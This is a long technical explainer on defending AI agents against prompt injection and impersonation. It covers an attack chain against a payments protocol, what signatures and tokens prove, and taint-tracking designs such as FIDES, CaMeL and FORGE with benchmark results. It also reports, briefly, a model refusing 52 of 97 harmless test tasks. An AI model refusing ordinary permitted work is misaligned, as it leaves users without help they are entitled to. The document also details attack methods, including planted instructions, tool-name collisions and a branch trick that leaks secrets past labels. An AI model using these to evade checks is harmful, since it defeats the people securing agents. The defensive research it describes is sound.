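3. The competitor's server returns correct quotes, and nothing looks wrong. But each request reveals the identifiers of a live transaction and its cart, the amounts, and a reference used with the credentials provider.
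4. The competitor calls the credentials provider's tools and attaches a real transaction identifier.
5. The credentials provider decides whom to trust by the channel on which a call arrives. A merchant's channel looks legitimate, so it carries out operations that the competitor's role doesn't permit.

The competitor needs to exploit both weaknesses, because the name collision gives it information but no authority, and a call to the credentials provider achieves nothing without a live transaction to attach it to. An analyst who rates each weakness separately might therefore underrate both.

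The researchers demonstrated the attack on a test system they had built, because no complete public version of the payments protocol existed. The demonstration shows that the attack works when tool names have no fixed link to servers and a shared service authorises calls by channel. It is not known how many real platforms will meet both conditions.

#### Why the signatures stay valid

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved some content and that nobody has changed it since. In the payments protocol, the merchant signs the finished checkout. The purchase and payment authorisations each contain a hash of that checkout, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The parties that verify the authorisations check that both hashes match the signed checkout. If anyone changes an item or a price, the checkout's hash changes and the check fails.

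The competitor doesn't change c. Its server returns correct quotes, so the camera store signs a genuine checkout and the shopper approves the right camera at the right price. All the misuse happens in the tool calls, which don't identify the server that answered or the role that called. The platform signs the calls under its own identity, so the log contains only the platform's identity.

Checking the same signatures more carefully would therefore not help. Aviv and colleagues add that a formal security proof of the protocol would also miss such an attack if it modelled only the signed documents.

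Their remedy addresses each weakness separately. The shopping agent fixes which server may answer for each tool at the start of the session, rejects duplicate names and allows no changes during the session. Each tool call carries a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction identifier. The credentials provider uses this signature to authorise the call. The provider's most sensitive tools also require a token issued to one caller for one transaction.

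The role confusion is also easier for a reviewer to find than the name collision. The researchers' scanner detected the role confusion in all five runs just by examining code and settings. The same examination never found the name collision, which was discovered only when a language model compared the tools and data formats the different roles used.

### What each defence proves

Each defence can verify only one fact, though many vendors advertise their agents as "verified". The table lists that fact for six common defences.

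| Defence | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transport | The server controls the web address that the client asked for, and nobody altered the data on the way | That the address belongs to the right company |
| Signed agent card | The card is unchanged since the holder of a certain key signed it | That the key belongs to the supplier, or that its agent is honest |
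| Tool names bound to servers | The call goes to the server that the firm chose | That the firm chose the right server |
| Session-bound identity | The same party answers throughout a task | Who that party is |
| Delegated credentials limited to a task | A login service allowed certain actions for a limited time | That the holder is the intended one, or that the user wants this action |
| Authentication of the caller's role | The caller holds a key for that role | That nobody has manipulated the caller's model |

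#### Encrypted transport

Ordinary encrypted web connections authenticate only the server. Under mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, so the supplier's agent could confirm that a request came from the firm. In *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, Huang and Habler (2025) rate impersonation as a high risk for A2A and recommend mutual TLS against it. But mutual TLS would have done little in the payments demonstration, because the competitor was a genuine merchant using a genuine channel.

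#### Signed cards

The same information can appear in a card with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the card's signature. A2A 1.0 therefore requires the signer to convert the card to a standard form before signing it, and the reader to repeat the conversion before checking the signature. Unlike an encrypted connection, the signature stays with the card, so it still protects a copy that has been cached or passed through a registry.

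A card's signature can include a link to the key that verifies it, so an attacker can sign a forged card with a new key and link to that key. The forged card's signature will then pass verification. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, whoever reads the card also needs a policy on which signers to accept.

An attacker might also remove the signature, since A2A permits unsigned cards, so checking signatures protects the firm only if the assistant refuses an unsigned card from a supplier that normally signs. A supplier might also sign its card carelessly, using a sample key from a published standard, whose secret half anyone can look up. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a checklist for website owners, tests for this.

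Huang and Habler suggest recording cards in a public log, like those that already exist for web certificates. The supplier could then watch the log for cards that others issue in its name and raise the alarm, though the log wouldn't stop anyone from issuing them.

#### Delegated credentials

A company can have a login service issue an agent a token instead of giving it a password. The token lists what the agent may do and when that permission ends. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so it matters a great deal where a token is valid.

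den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the danger with someone who searches the web for a travel-planning tool server and lands on a convincing page. A fake server can send the user's agent to a real company's login service, receive the resulting token and use it at the real company. MCP now requires the agent program to name the server for which it wants a token. A token for the fake server's address is then useless elsewhere, provided that the login service and the real server both enforce the limit.

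According to Zuplo, MCP also prohibits a server from accepting tokens meant for another service or passing on tokens it receives. These rules matter more as chains of agents get longer. *Threat Taxonomy* lists attacks in which an agent in the middle of a chain gains access because others send their tokens through it.

Under A2A, a remote agent that needs more permission partway through a task pauses the task and explains what it needs. The request can travel back along the chain to a person. Ghumare advises sending the credential by a separate route, because every agent along the chain could otherwise read it. The pause doesn't grant any permission, and a credential supplied for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones.

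The firm could issue the email assistant a new token for each request. The token would let it read one customer's record and send that customer one email, and would expire after ten minutes. An impostor who obtained the token, or a stranger whose PDF had fooled the model, could do little with it. This is the milder version of David C's rule, except that the mail and records servers enforce it instead of the agent program.

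#### When the agent is genuine

These defences help little if an attacker has taken control of the genuine supplier's agent, for example through a prompt injection, because the agent would still have the right address, key and role. The firm should therefore treat text from an authenticated agent as untrusted. Authentication still matters, because a false identity can put the wrong taint label on everything the impostor sends.

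There is also little evidence on how well the defences work. In research on attacks against agents generally, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 in which anyone had tested the match.

### The state of the standards

In A2A 1.0, signing a card is optional, and clients should verify a signature if there is one. Ghumare considers client-side verification the most important security step for anyone building on A2A. However, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that published an agent card in August 2026, and only ten of the cards were in a form that a program following the standard could read, so a client that required valid, signed cards would have few agents to connect to.

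MCP's July 2026 version tightened the rules for logging in. An agent that uses many servers may deal with many login services, and a malicious login service could trick it into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. Login services should now state their identity when they reply, and the agent program must check any stated identity before it uses the code. A reply that leaves the identity out still passes this check. The agent program must also keep each login service's credentials separate and never reuse them with another service.

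*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six such changes and emphasises that ordinary web logins have used all six ideas for years. One of the changes may work against task-limited credentials. Under this change, when an agent needs an extra permission during a long task, its program should also request the earlier permissions again. This avoids interruptions, but the agent can accumulate access as the task continues.

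Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that the changes improve how a client logs in to a server but leave the agent's identity, permission for each request, delegation and audit outside the specification. Tigera sells security products, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the payments demonstration exploited two of these. The credentials provider didn't check the role behind each request, and the log couldn't show who had made it.

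In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), logins were optional, and servers running on the user's own computer were to take their credentials from the computer's settings (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The MCP project now has a stable extension that lets a company's administrator decide centrally which servers staff can use. This would reduce the risk of an employee installing a look-alike server, though the administrator could still choose the wrong one.

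Proposals for stronger identity are at an early stage. Two are drafts hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and lets anyone submit a draft. *Agent-SD-JWT* (February 2026) would let an agent prove its identity while revealing only part of its card, but the draft was due to expire on 1 September. *MCP Tool Surface Names* (May 2026) proposes that all tools from one operator share a prefix.

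The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. NIST proposed a project to test how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments.

The firm already knows its supplier, so it doesn't need to wait for a standard. It can get the supplier's web address and signing key from a known contact, store both in the agent program's settings and switch off automatic discovery. If the key changes, the assistant stops requesting quotes until someone has phoned the supplier. A shopping agent that buys from merchants it has never dealt with has to rely instead on a registry or signer to vouch for them, and A2A doesn't specify which registries or signers to trust.

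## How taint tracking works while an agent runs

Authentication can establish who sent the assistant a piece of text, but an ordinary agent program doesn't keep track of the sender once the text is in the prompt. A program that uses taint tracking keeps track by labelling each piece of incoming data and working out a label for everything derived from it. It checks the labels before each tool call.

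The theory behind taint tracking dates to 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model in which every value in a program belongs to a security class, and information may pass from one class to another only if a fixed ordering of the classes allows it. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, later labelled private data such as the phone's location and tracked it through apps to catch any app that sent it elsewhere.

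In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs go into each result. In a language model, any sentence in the prompt may affect any part of the reply, so taint labels are harder to keep accurate. Much of the research on this problem builds on two designs from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL.

### Labels and the join rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

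When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text based on both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both labels being combined. Labels with an ordering and a join for every pair form a lattice, the structure used in Denning's model. A join never makes a label less strict, so relaxing a label requires a deliberate exception. This is either endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted, or declassification, which lets more people read the data.

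An integrity label can also be the set of people who may have written part of the data. The join of two labels is then the union of their sets, so the sets grow as the program combines data. A firm using these labels could see which customers might have influenced a poisoned note in its assistant's memory.

The labels come from small pieces of code wrapped around each tool. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

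| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The account manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A customer's email | Untrusted | The customer and the account manager |
| Text from an attachment | Untrusted | The same people as for the email it came with |
| A customer's record | Trusted, except for anything the customer typed in | That customer and the firm's staff |
| A quote from the supplier's agent | Untrusted | The supplier and the firm's staff |

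The wrapper can label the parts of an email separately. A mail server can authenticate the sender's address, for example, so the address may be trusted even though the body isn't. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the test attacks targeted it. A firm has no such list of attacks, so it has to judge each field itself. If it wrongly labels a field as trusted, an attack through that field will pass the later integrity checks.

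### The agent loop with labels

FIDES adds labels to the usual agent loop as follows:

1. The program puts the user's request and the tool descriptions into the context, and labels them trusted and public.
2. It sends the context to the model. The reply takes the label of the entire context, because nobody can tell which parts of it influenced the reply.
3. If the reply is a final answer, the program shows it to the user, along with its label, and stops.
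4. If the reply is a tool call, the program compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. If they break the policy, the tool doesn't run. The simplest version of the loop then ends the task, but in the experiments the program told the model about the refusal and let it try something else.
5. If the call complies, the program runs the tool. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data that the tool read.
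6. Anything that the tool wrote to storage takes the same label.
7. The program adds the result to the context, joins the result's label to the context's label, and returns to step 2.

Step 6 deals with the false note about the auditor, which access controls and integrity checks couldn't stop. The note is stored as untrusted because it came from a stranger's email, so the context becomes untrusted again when the assistant reads the note later.

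Step 1 assumes the tool descriptions are honest. If the firm labelled the attachment reader's description as untrusted, the context would be untrusted from the start, and the assistant could never take an action that requires trust. The firm could safely label a description as trusted if it had written the description itself.

The rule in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method from earlier research, in which the program looks for the messages that actually influenced the reply and queries the model again with only those messages. The new reply is usually about as useful and may have a less restrictive label. FIDES leaves this method out for simplicity.

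### Two policies on tool calls

The program needs a policy for each tool. Costa and colleagues propose two general ones:

- Trusted action: the model must have chosen the call in a trusted context. In its strict form, the policy also requires every argument to be trusted.
- Permitted readers: everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, R must be a subset of S.

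Under the permitted-readers policy, an attacker can still trigger a call, but the damage is limited because the data can go only to people who were already allowed to see it. The trusted-action policy lets the assistant send private data to someone new, but only when no untrusted text could have prompted the action, so the user presumably wanted it.

A firm can require both policies or accept either. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require a trusted action for tools that change things. For tools that send data out, they accept a call that satisfies either policy, and they require no check for tools that only read. They consider these rules sufficient for most practical cases.

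### One request under the basic rule

Suppose the account manager asks the assistant, "Summarise today's customer emails and send the summary to my manager." That manager is the firm's sales director, whose address is in the agent program's settings. Three emails have arrived, from Ada, Ben and a stranger. In the third, the stranger tells the assistant to send customer records to an outside address. The email tool accepts calls that satisfy either policy.

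The context starts out trusted and public, so the call to read the emails goes ahead. Each email is untrusted, and only its sender and the account manager may read it. The join of the three emails' labels is untrusted, with the account manager as the only permitted reader, and it becomes the context's label.

The model then writes a summary and issues a call to email it to the director. The call, the address and the summary all take the context's label. The call is untrusted, so it fails the first policy. It also fails the second, because the director isn't a permitted reader of the emails, so the program refuses to send the summary.

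If the stranger's text had fooled the model, the malicious call would have had the same label and been refused too. The rule blocks the task along with the attack, a problem called over-tainting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with the strictest label and the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart.

The firm could try to fix this by letting all staff read customers' emails. The permitted-readers policy would then allow the summary, but it would also allow any other message to a colleague that the stranger's text caused the model to write. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert.

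### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

A better solution is to keep the emails out of the context. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model never sees the untrusted text, only the names of the variables, which it can use in later calls.

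FIDES puts a result into a variable only if the result's label is stricter than the current context's. It checks each field separately, so the number of emails and their arrival times may still be visible to the planning model while the subjects and bodies stay hidden. This is as secure as hiding everything, and it gives the planning model more information.

The account manager's request now takes three calls:

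| Call that the planning model requests | What it gets back | Label of the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's emails | The variable names `email_1`, `email_2` and `email_3` | Untrusted; each email's sender and the account manager may read it |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise the three variables | The variable name `summary` | Untrusted; only the account manager may read it |
| Email `summary` to the director | Confirmation that the email has gone | None |

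No untrusted text has entered the context, so the third call comes from a trusted context. The director's address is also trusted because it comes from the program's settings. The controller replaces the name `summary` with the actual text just before it sends the email, so only the body is untrusted.

The strict form of the trusted-action policy would still block this call because the body is untrusted. FIDES therefore lets the firm set a policy for each argument. A sensible policy for the email tool requires a trusted call and a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body. The director still isn't permitted to read the emails, but the either-or rule allows the call because the action is trusted. In effect, the account manager, who may read the emails, has declassified the summary by asking for it.

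The stranger's email can no longer make the assistant look up records or write to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow instructions in the email, but it can only return text. An attacker could still make the summary empty or false, or have it include a request to the director. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could also hide private data in a message using invisible characters. This matters most when the message goes to the attacker, for example as a reply to their email. The summary keeps its untrusted label, so the firm could at least send it with a warning.

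### Tasks that depend on the data

Hiding the emails works for this request because the same three calls are right whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. If Sol(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data is d, then a task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

⋂ Sol(d) ≠ ∅

Some data-independent tasks don't need a quarantined model. For instance, the planning model can forward three emails without reading them just by passing the variables that hold them to the email tool.

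A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls always works. An example is "If Ada has asked for a quote, request one from the supplier." The assistant must call the supplier's agent if Ada has asked and must not call it otherwise, so the planning model needs some information about Ada's email.

Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test suite for agents. They found that 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

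FIDES has a tool that lets the planning model inspect a variable. If the model inspects the whole of Ada's email, the context becomes untrusted, just as in the basic loop. But the model doesn't need the whole email. It needs the answer to a yes-or-no question:

1. The planning model requests Ada's latest email, which goes into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the email requests a quote, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
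3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the product and quantity, which go into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the tool that requests quotes.

The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the limit in step 2. It lets the model generate only one of the two permitted answers, so a malicious sentence can't get through. Willison's original proposal already allowed the planning model to see answers from a fixed list of categories.

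#### How much a short answer can carry

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, while free text has no fixed limit. FIDES adds the data's type to its label, ordering the types from yes-or-no to fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no in a decision where it would block untrusted free text, which is a controlled form of endorsement. The answer may still be false, but the attacker can choose only between outcomes that the planning model has already prepared for.

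Often the attacker gains nothing by fooling the quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects invoices and asks a separate model, for each file, whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included by fooling that model, but submitting a real invoice would have achieved the same thing. Similarly, a stranger who tricks the quarantined model into reporting a request for a quote could have just requested one.

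One bit matters much more when it determines something an outsider shouldn't control, such as whether a customer has already paid. The question should therefore be about what the sender is asking for, and the facts should come from the firm's own records.

Yes-or-no answers can also add up to a lot of information. Answers about 20 emails can carry up to 20 bits, enough to distinguish more than a million cases. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so FIDES's label doesn't show how many such answers the planning model has received. A firm could limit the effect by using each answer only to decide how to handle the email it came from.

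In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that these exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy accepts an untrusted value because it is short, a reviewer of that run can't tell whether the exception worked as intended or let a real leak through. In their programming language for agents, endorsement is a separate command, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. There is also little evidence about how short answers perform in practice, because Costa and colleagues left them out of their experiments, and most of the AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

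### CaMeL's program written in advance

The planning model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, while in CaMeL it writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data.

The DeepMind researchers had found a weakness in the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges and explains. Keeping the plan safe doesn't keep the data in it safe. Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to send Ada a copy of her record, at the address she gives in her latest email. The planning model might write this program:

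```
email   = read_latest_email(sender="Ada")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which reply address does this give?", email)
record  = look_up_record("Ada")
send_email(to=address, body=record)
```

The plan is correct, and no email can change it. But if Ada's email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, hidden text in that message might get the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. A system with only two models and a controller would then send Ada's record to the stranger.

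CaMeL prevents this by tracking each value while the program runs. The planning model writes the program in a restricted version of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it step by step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter attaches two facts to every value, the sources it came from and the people who may read it, which are called the value's capabilities. In the example, the interpreter records that `address` came from the email, and that only Ada and the firm's staff may read `record`.

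Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short piece of Python code that examines the arguments and their capabilities, then allows the call or denies it with a reason. For the email tool, the firm could require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the body. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of Ada's record, so the interpreter would block the email or ask the account manager to approve it. It would do the same if Ada had given a genuine new address that the firm didn't have on file.

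#### Branches in the plan

A CaMeL program can contain branches, such as "if the email asks for a quote, request one". Data from an email can then determine which branch runs. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write, and calls this control-flow integrity, after a similar property in conventional software security. A branch works much like a yes-or-no answer in FIDES, except that the planning model never sees the answer.

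The planning model has to foresee every situation that might call for a different action. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks average 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For agents that operate a computer through its screens and menus, one version of CaMeL needed plans averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because each plan had to allow for whatever might appear on the screen.

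Branches can also reveal secrets. Suppose a program sends an email only if a customer's balance is above a certain amount. Even if the email doesn't mention the balance, its arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. This is an implicit flow, which FIDES doesn't track. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all implicit flows would amount to banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, and they note that TaintDroid made the same compromise. CaMeL marks everything inside a branch with the label of the condition, so it would block this email, although Garby and colleagues found other ways secrets can escape.

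#### Comparing the two designs

| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | One call at a time, as results come in | Once, before the agent reads any untrusted data |
| What the planning model sees | Trusted results and short answers, or hidden text if it accepts an untrusted context | The user's request and descriptions of the tools |
| What the labels record | Trusted or untrusted, and who may read the data | Where the data came from, and who may read it |
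| What the policies look like | A few general rules about labels | Code for each tool |

CaMeL's policies can express more than FIDES's basic integrity label, which distinguishes only trusted from untrusted data. For instance, with CaMeL the firm could require an address to come only from the customer records. But Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA* that CaMeL's protection depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

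CaMeL also helps protect privacy. Its planning model never receives the results of tool calls, so neither does the company that hosts it. Extracting and summarising text is easier than planning, so a smaller model may be good enough for the quarantined role. The firm could run that model on its own computers and keep customers' emails away from the cloud provider.

#### Plans that use stored notes

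Both designs have difficulty with persistent memory. The planning model needs information about the memory's contents to use it, but reading the stored notes would expose the model to any malicious text in them.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its label and a short description. For each new request, the planning model receives only the descriptions and uses them to write a plan. The program fetches the stored values and restores their original labels while it carries out the plan.

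In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice, and on Tuesday tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. The planning model can find the invoice from its description and plan the payment, but the account number still has its untrusted label from Monday, so the payment tool's policy blocks the payment. Similarly, the email assistant's planning model might see that a note about report recipients exists, but the auditor's address in it would fail the email tool's recipient check.

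### "Do what today's emails ask"

In a case study of an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. That is reasonable for a personal assistant whose user says what to do, but not for the small firm, where the account manager asks the assistant each morning to deal with new requests. The instructions are in the customers' emails, so the plan has to come from untrusted text.

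Labels can't solve this directly because they record who wrote an instruction, and both Ada's order and the stranger's request for records come from outside the firm. The planning model needs the emails to write a plan, but reading them makes its context untrusted, and the program then refuses every action that requires trust. If the quarantined model wrote the plan instead, an attacker could control the plan through it.

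The firm could prepare for the usual requests. The quarantined model would assign each email to one of a few categories, such as a new order, an invoice question or a change of address, and the planning model would have a fixed plan for each. Anything else would go to the account manager. This is safe and probably covers most of the work, but it turns the agent into something close to a conventional workflow.

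A person can also endorse the email. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks. If the agent reads it without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate actions. If the user endorses it first, that one decision is enough, and the agent can do all ten tasks in a trusted context. But the endorsement covers every sentence in the email, so if the user overlooks a malicious one, the agent may carry it out with the user's full authority.

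The permitted-readers policy can handle many requests without either step. The agent program could start a separate run for each email, with an empty context. When the assistant reads Ada's email and looks up her record, the context becomes untrusted, but Ada remains a permitted reader of everything in it, so the assistant may reply to her. If hidden text in her email makes the assistant look up Ben's record as well, the join removes Ada from the permitted readers and the program blocks the reply. This achieves much the same as the milder version of David C's rule, and also depends on knowing who the sender is. But it covers only replies to the sender. If Ada's order needs a quote, the assistant has to pass details from her email to the supplier, who isn't a permitted reader, so the account manager would have to approve the request.

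## What run-time taint tracking costs and misses

Taint tracking makes an agent refuse some legitimate work, and it still lets certain leaks and attacks through. Researchers have mostly measured these refusals with AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for agents, and have found most of the leaks by studying how the tracking systems work.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank account, Slack channels and a travel booking service. They contain 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 attack goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Researchers first let the agent do each task without an attack. They then pair every task with every attack goal in the same environment, which gives 949 combinations. For each combination, they plant the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's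 task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

The studies below mostly use the same kind of attack, which assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools but doesn't adapt the planted text to the defence. The newest models often ignore this text. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a version of AgentDojo with several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any taint tracking. They caution that attackers who adapt their wording have succeeded against every leading model tested. AgentDojo is therefore now better at measuring how much a defence hinders the agent than how much protection it gives. Even the measurements of hindrance can be hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks.

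### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each environment.

| Environment | Tasks | Ordinary agent loop | Ordinary loop with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75% | 37% | 59% |
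| Travel | 20 | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 16 | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 21 | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 97 | 82% | 41% | 52% |

Adding labels and policies to the ordinary agent loop halved the number of completed tasks, because the first untrusted email or web page tainted everything that followed. FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding untrusted text in variables. Travel was the only environment where it did worse than the loop with labels and policies alone. The policies there allowed many actions even in an untrusted context, so hiding the text just made the work harder.

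Most of the remaining drop in task completion came from the model. With the policies switched off, FIDES still completed only 61% of the tasks, so refusals did not cause 21 of the 30 lost points. GPT-4o mixed up the names of variables and made unnecessary calls, such as fetching a list of Slack channels when the user had already named the channel. OpenAI's o1, a model built for longer reasoning, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

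Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on instructions in a file, which the policies forbid, so a better model wouldn't prevent these failures.

In return, the policies stopped every attack, whereas the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary loop. The set-up partly explains this result, because the team had labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that the test attacks used. A much simpler defence, which has the model list the tools the task needs at the start and removes the rest, let 20 attacks through.

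### CaMeL with and without its policies

Garby and colleagues recount that two attacks succeeded in the CaMeL paper's own evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's text in the answer as a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without its policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the last figure is wide, from about 11% to 64%. But a separate test on the Slack tasks gave a similar result, with CaMeL completing 7 of 21 under its policies.

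The policies added little security on this benchmark. Without them, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with them, none of 588 did. A plan written in advance already defeats most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 banking pairs the attacker needs an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would include.

The two exceptions both occurred in a task to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, which could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it let the file's author choose the actions.

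### Checking arguments instead of the whole context

A policy can be less strict if it takes into account where each part of an action came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that does this. It records each message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to those it may have influenced. Before a tool runs, FORGE checks the proposed call and its history against rules written in Datalog, a logic-based query language.

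FORGE's provenance policy permits an action in an untrusted context if the important details come from a trusted source. For example, an email's recipient must appear in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. The user must also have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion, and usually for that particular target. If the user says "delete the largest file", FORGE identifies the largest file from the file listing and blocks the deletion of any other. It also compares all the listings the agent has seen. Otherwise, an agent that read the list again after the deletion could delete the next largest file too.

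Palumbo and colleagues compared policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. In every row of this table, the agent also had a built-in AgentDojo defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Removing unneeded tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
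| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy completed almost twice as many tasks as FIDES's policy, with about the same security. The attack success rates in the last column are partly a scoring error, because the benchmark counts some attacks that the agent attempted but FORGE blocked. Without those, both policies' rates are 0.3% or below. Repeating the request raises the task completion rate, which is 79.0% without it, but one attack in seven still succeeds.

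The 33.2% is well below the 52% that Costa and colleagues measured for FIDES, probably because Palumbo and colleagues tested FIDES's policy without its planner. They applied the policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, which reads untrusted text directly and so taints its context at once. The closest match in the FIDES paper is the ordinary loop with labels and policies, at 41%. The version in FORGE also seems stricter. It blocks every consequential action in an untrusted context, while Costa and colleagues let some tools run as long as no secret reached the wrong reader. The 33.2% is therefore best read as the result of adding FIDES's policy to an existing agent without redesigning it.

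The provenance policy also has gaps. In one travel task, the user asked for a hotel within a price limit, and the attacker asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the same dates. That hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the rules didn't check prices, so FORGE allowed the booking. FORGE also doesn't check the agent's final answer, so an attacker can still get the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

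The provenance policy would allow the email assistant to reply to Ada, whose address is in the firm's records, even after reading a stranger's email. But the published rules for recipients check where an address came from, not whether its owner may read the message. If Ada planted an instruction to send her Ben's record, her address would pass. The firm would need to add the permitted-readers policy and get a clearer request from the account manager, because "deal with new requests" is unclear about which effects the manager wants.

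### Secrets that escape through branches

Because CaMeL labels what happens inside a branch, it blocks the earlier example of an email that goes out only if a customer's balance is high. Garby and colleagues found that a program can get round this by using a branch that doesn't run. The trick dates from the 1970s. Here is a version for the email assistant, in which only the balance starts out secret:

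```
large = True
small = True
if balance > 1000:
    small = False
if small:
    large = False
if large:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="Hello")
```

| Step | If the balance is 5,000 | If the balance is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | Runs; `small` becomes False and secret | Doesn't run; `small` stays True and public |
| Second branch | Doesn't run; `large` stays True and public | Runs on a public condition; `large` becomes False and public |
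| Third branch | Runs on a public condition; the email goes out | Doesn't run; no email |

In both cases `large` ends up with a public label, yet its value shows whether the balance is above 1,000. CaMeL raises a variable's label when it carries out an assignment, but it never reaches the assignment to `large` when the balance is high. The same flaw can leave a trusted label on a value that depends on untrusted data.

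The standard remedy is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. With a balance of 5,000, the program would stop at `small = False` and send nothing.

An outsider would struggle to exploit this flaw in CaMeL, because the planning model writes the program before outsiders can influence it. The model would have to write a program that allows the exploit by accident, or because someone had poisoned the model. FIDES is more exposed because it doesn't track this kind of flow. Anyone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the data behind those choices.

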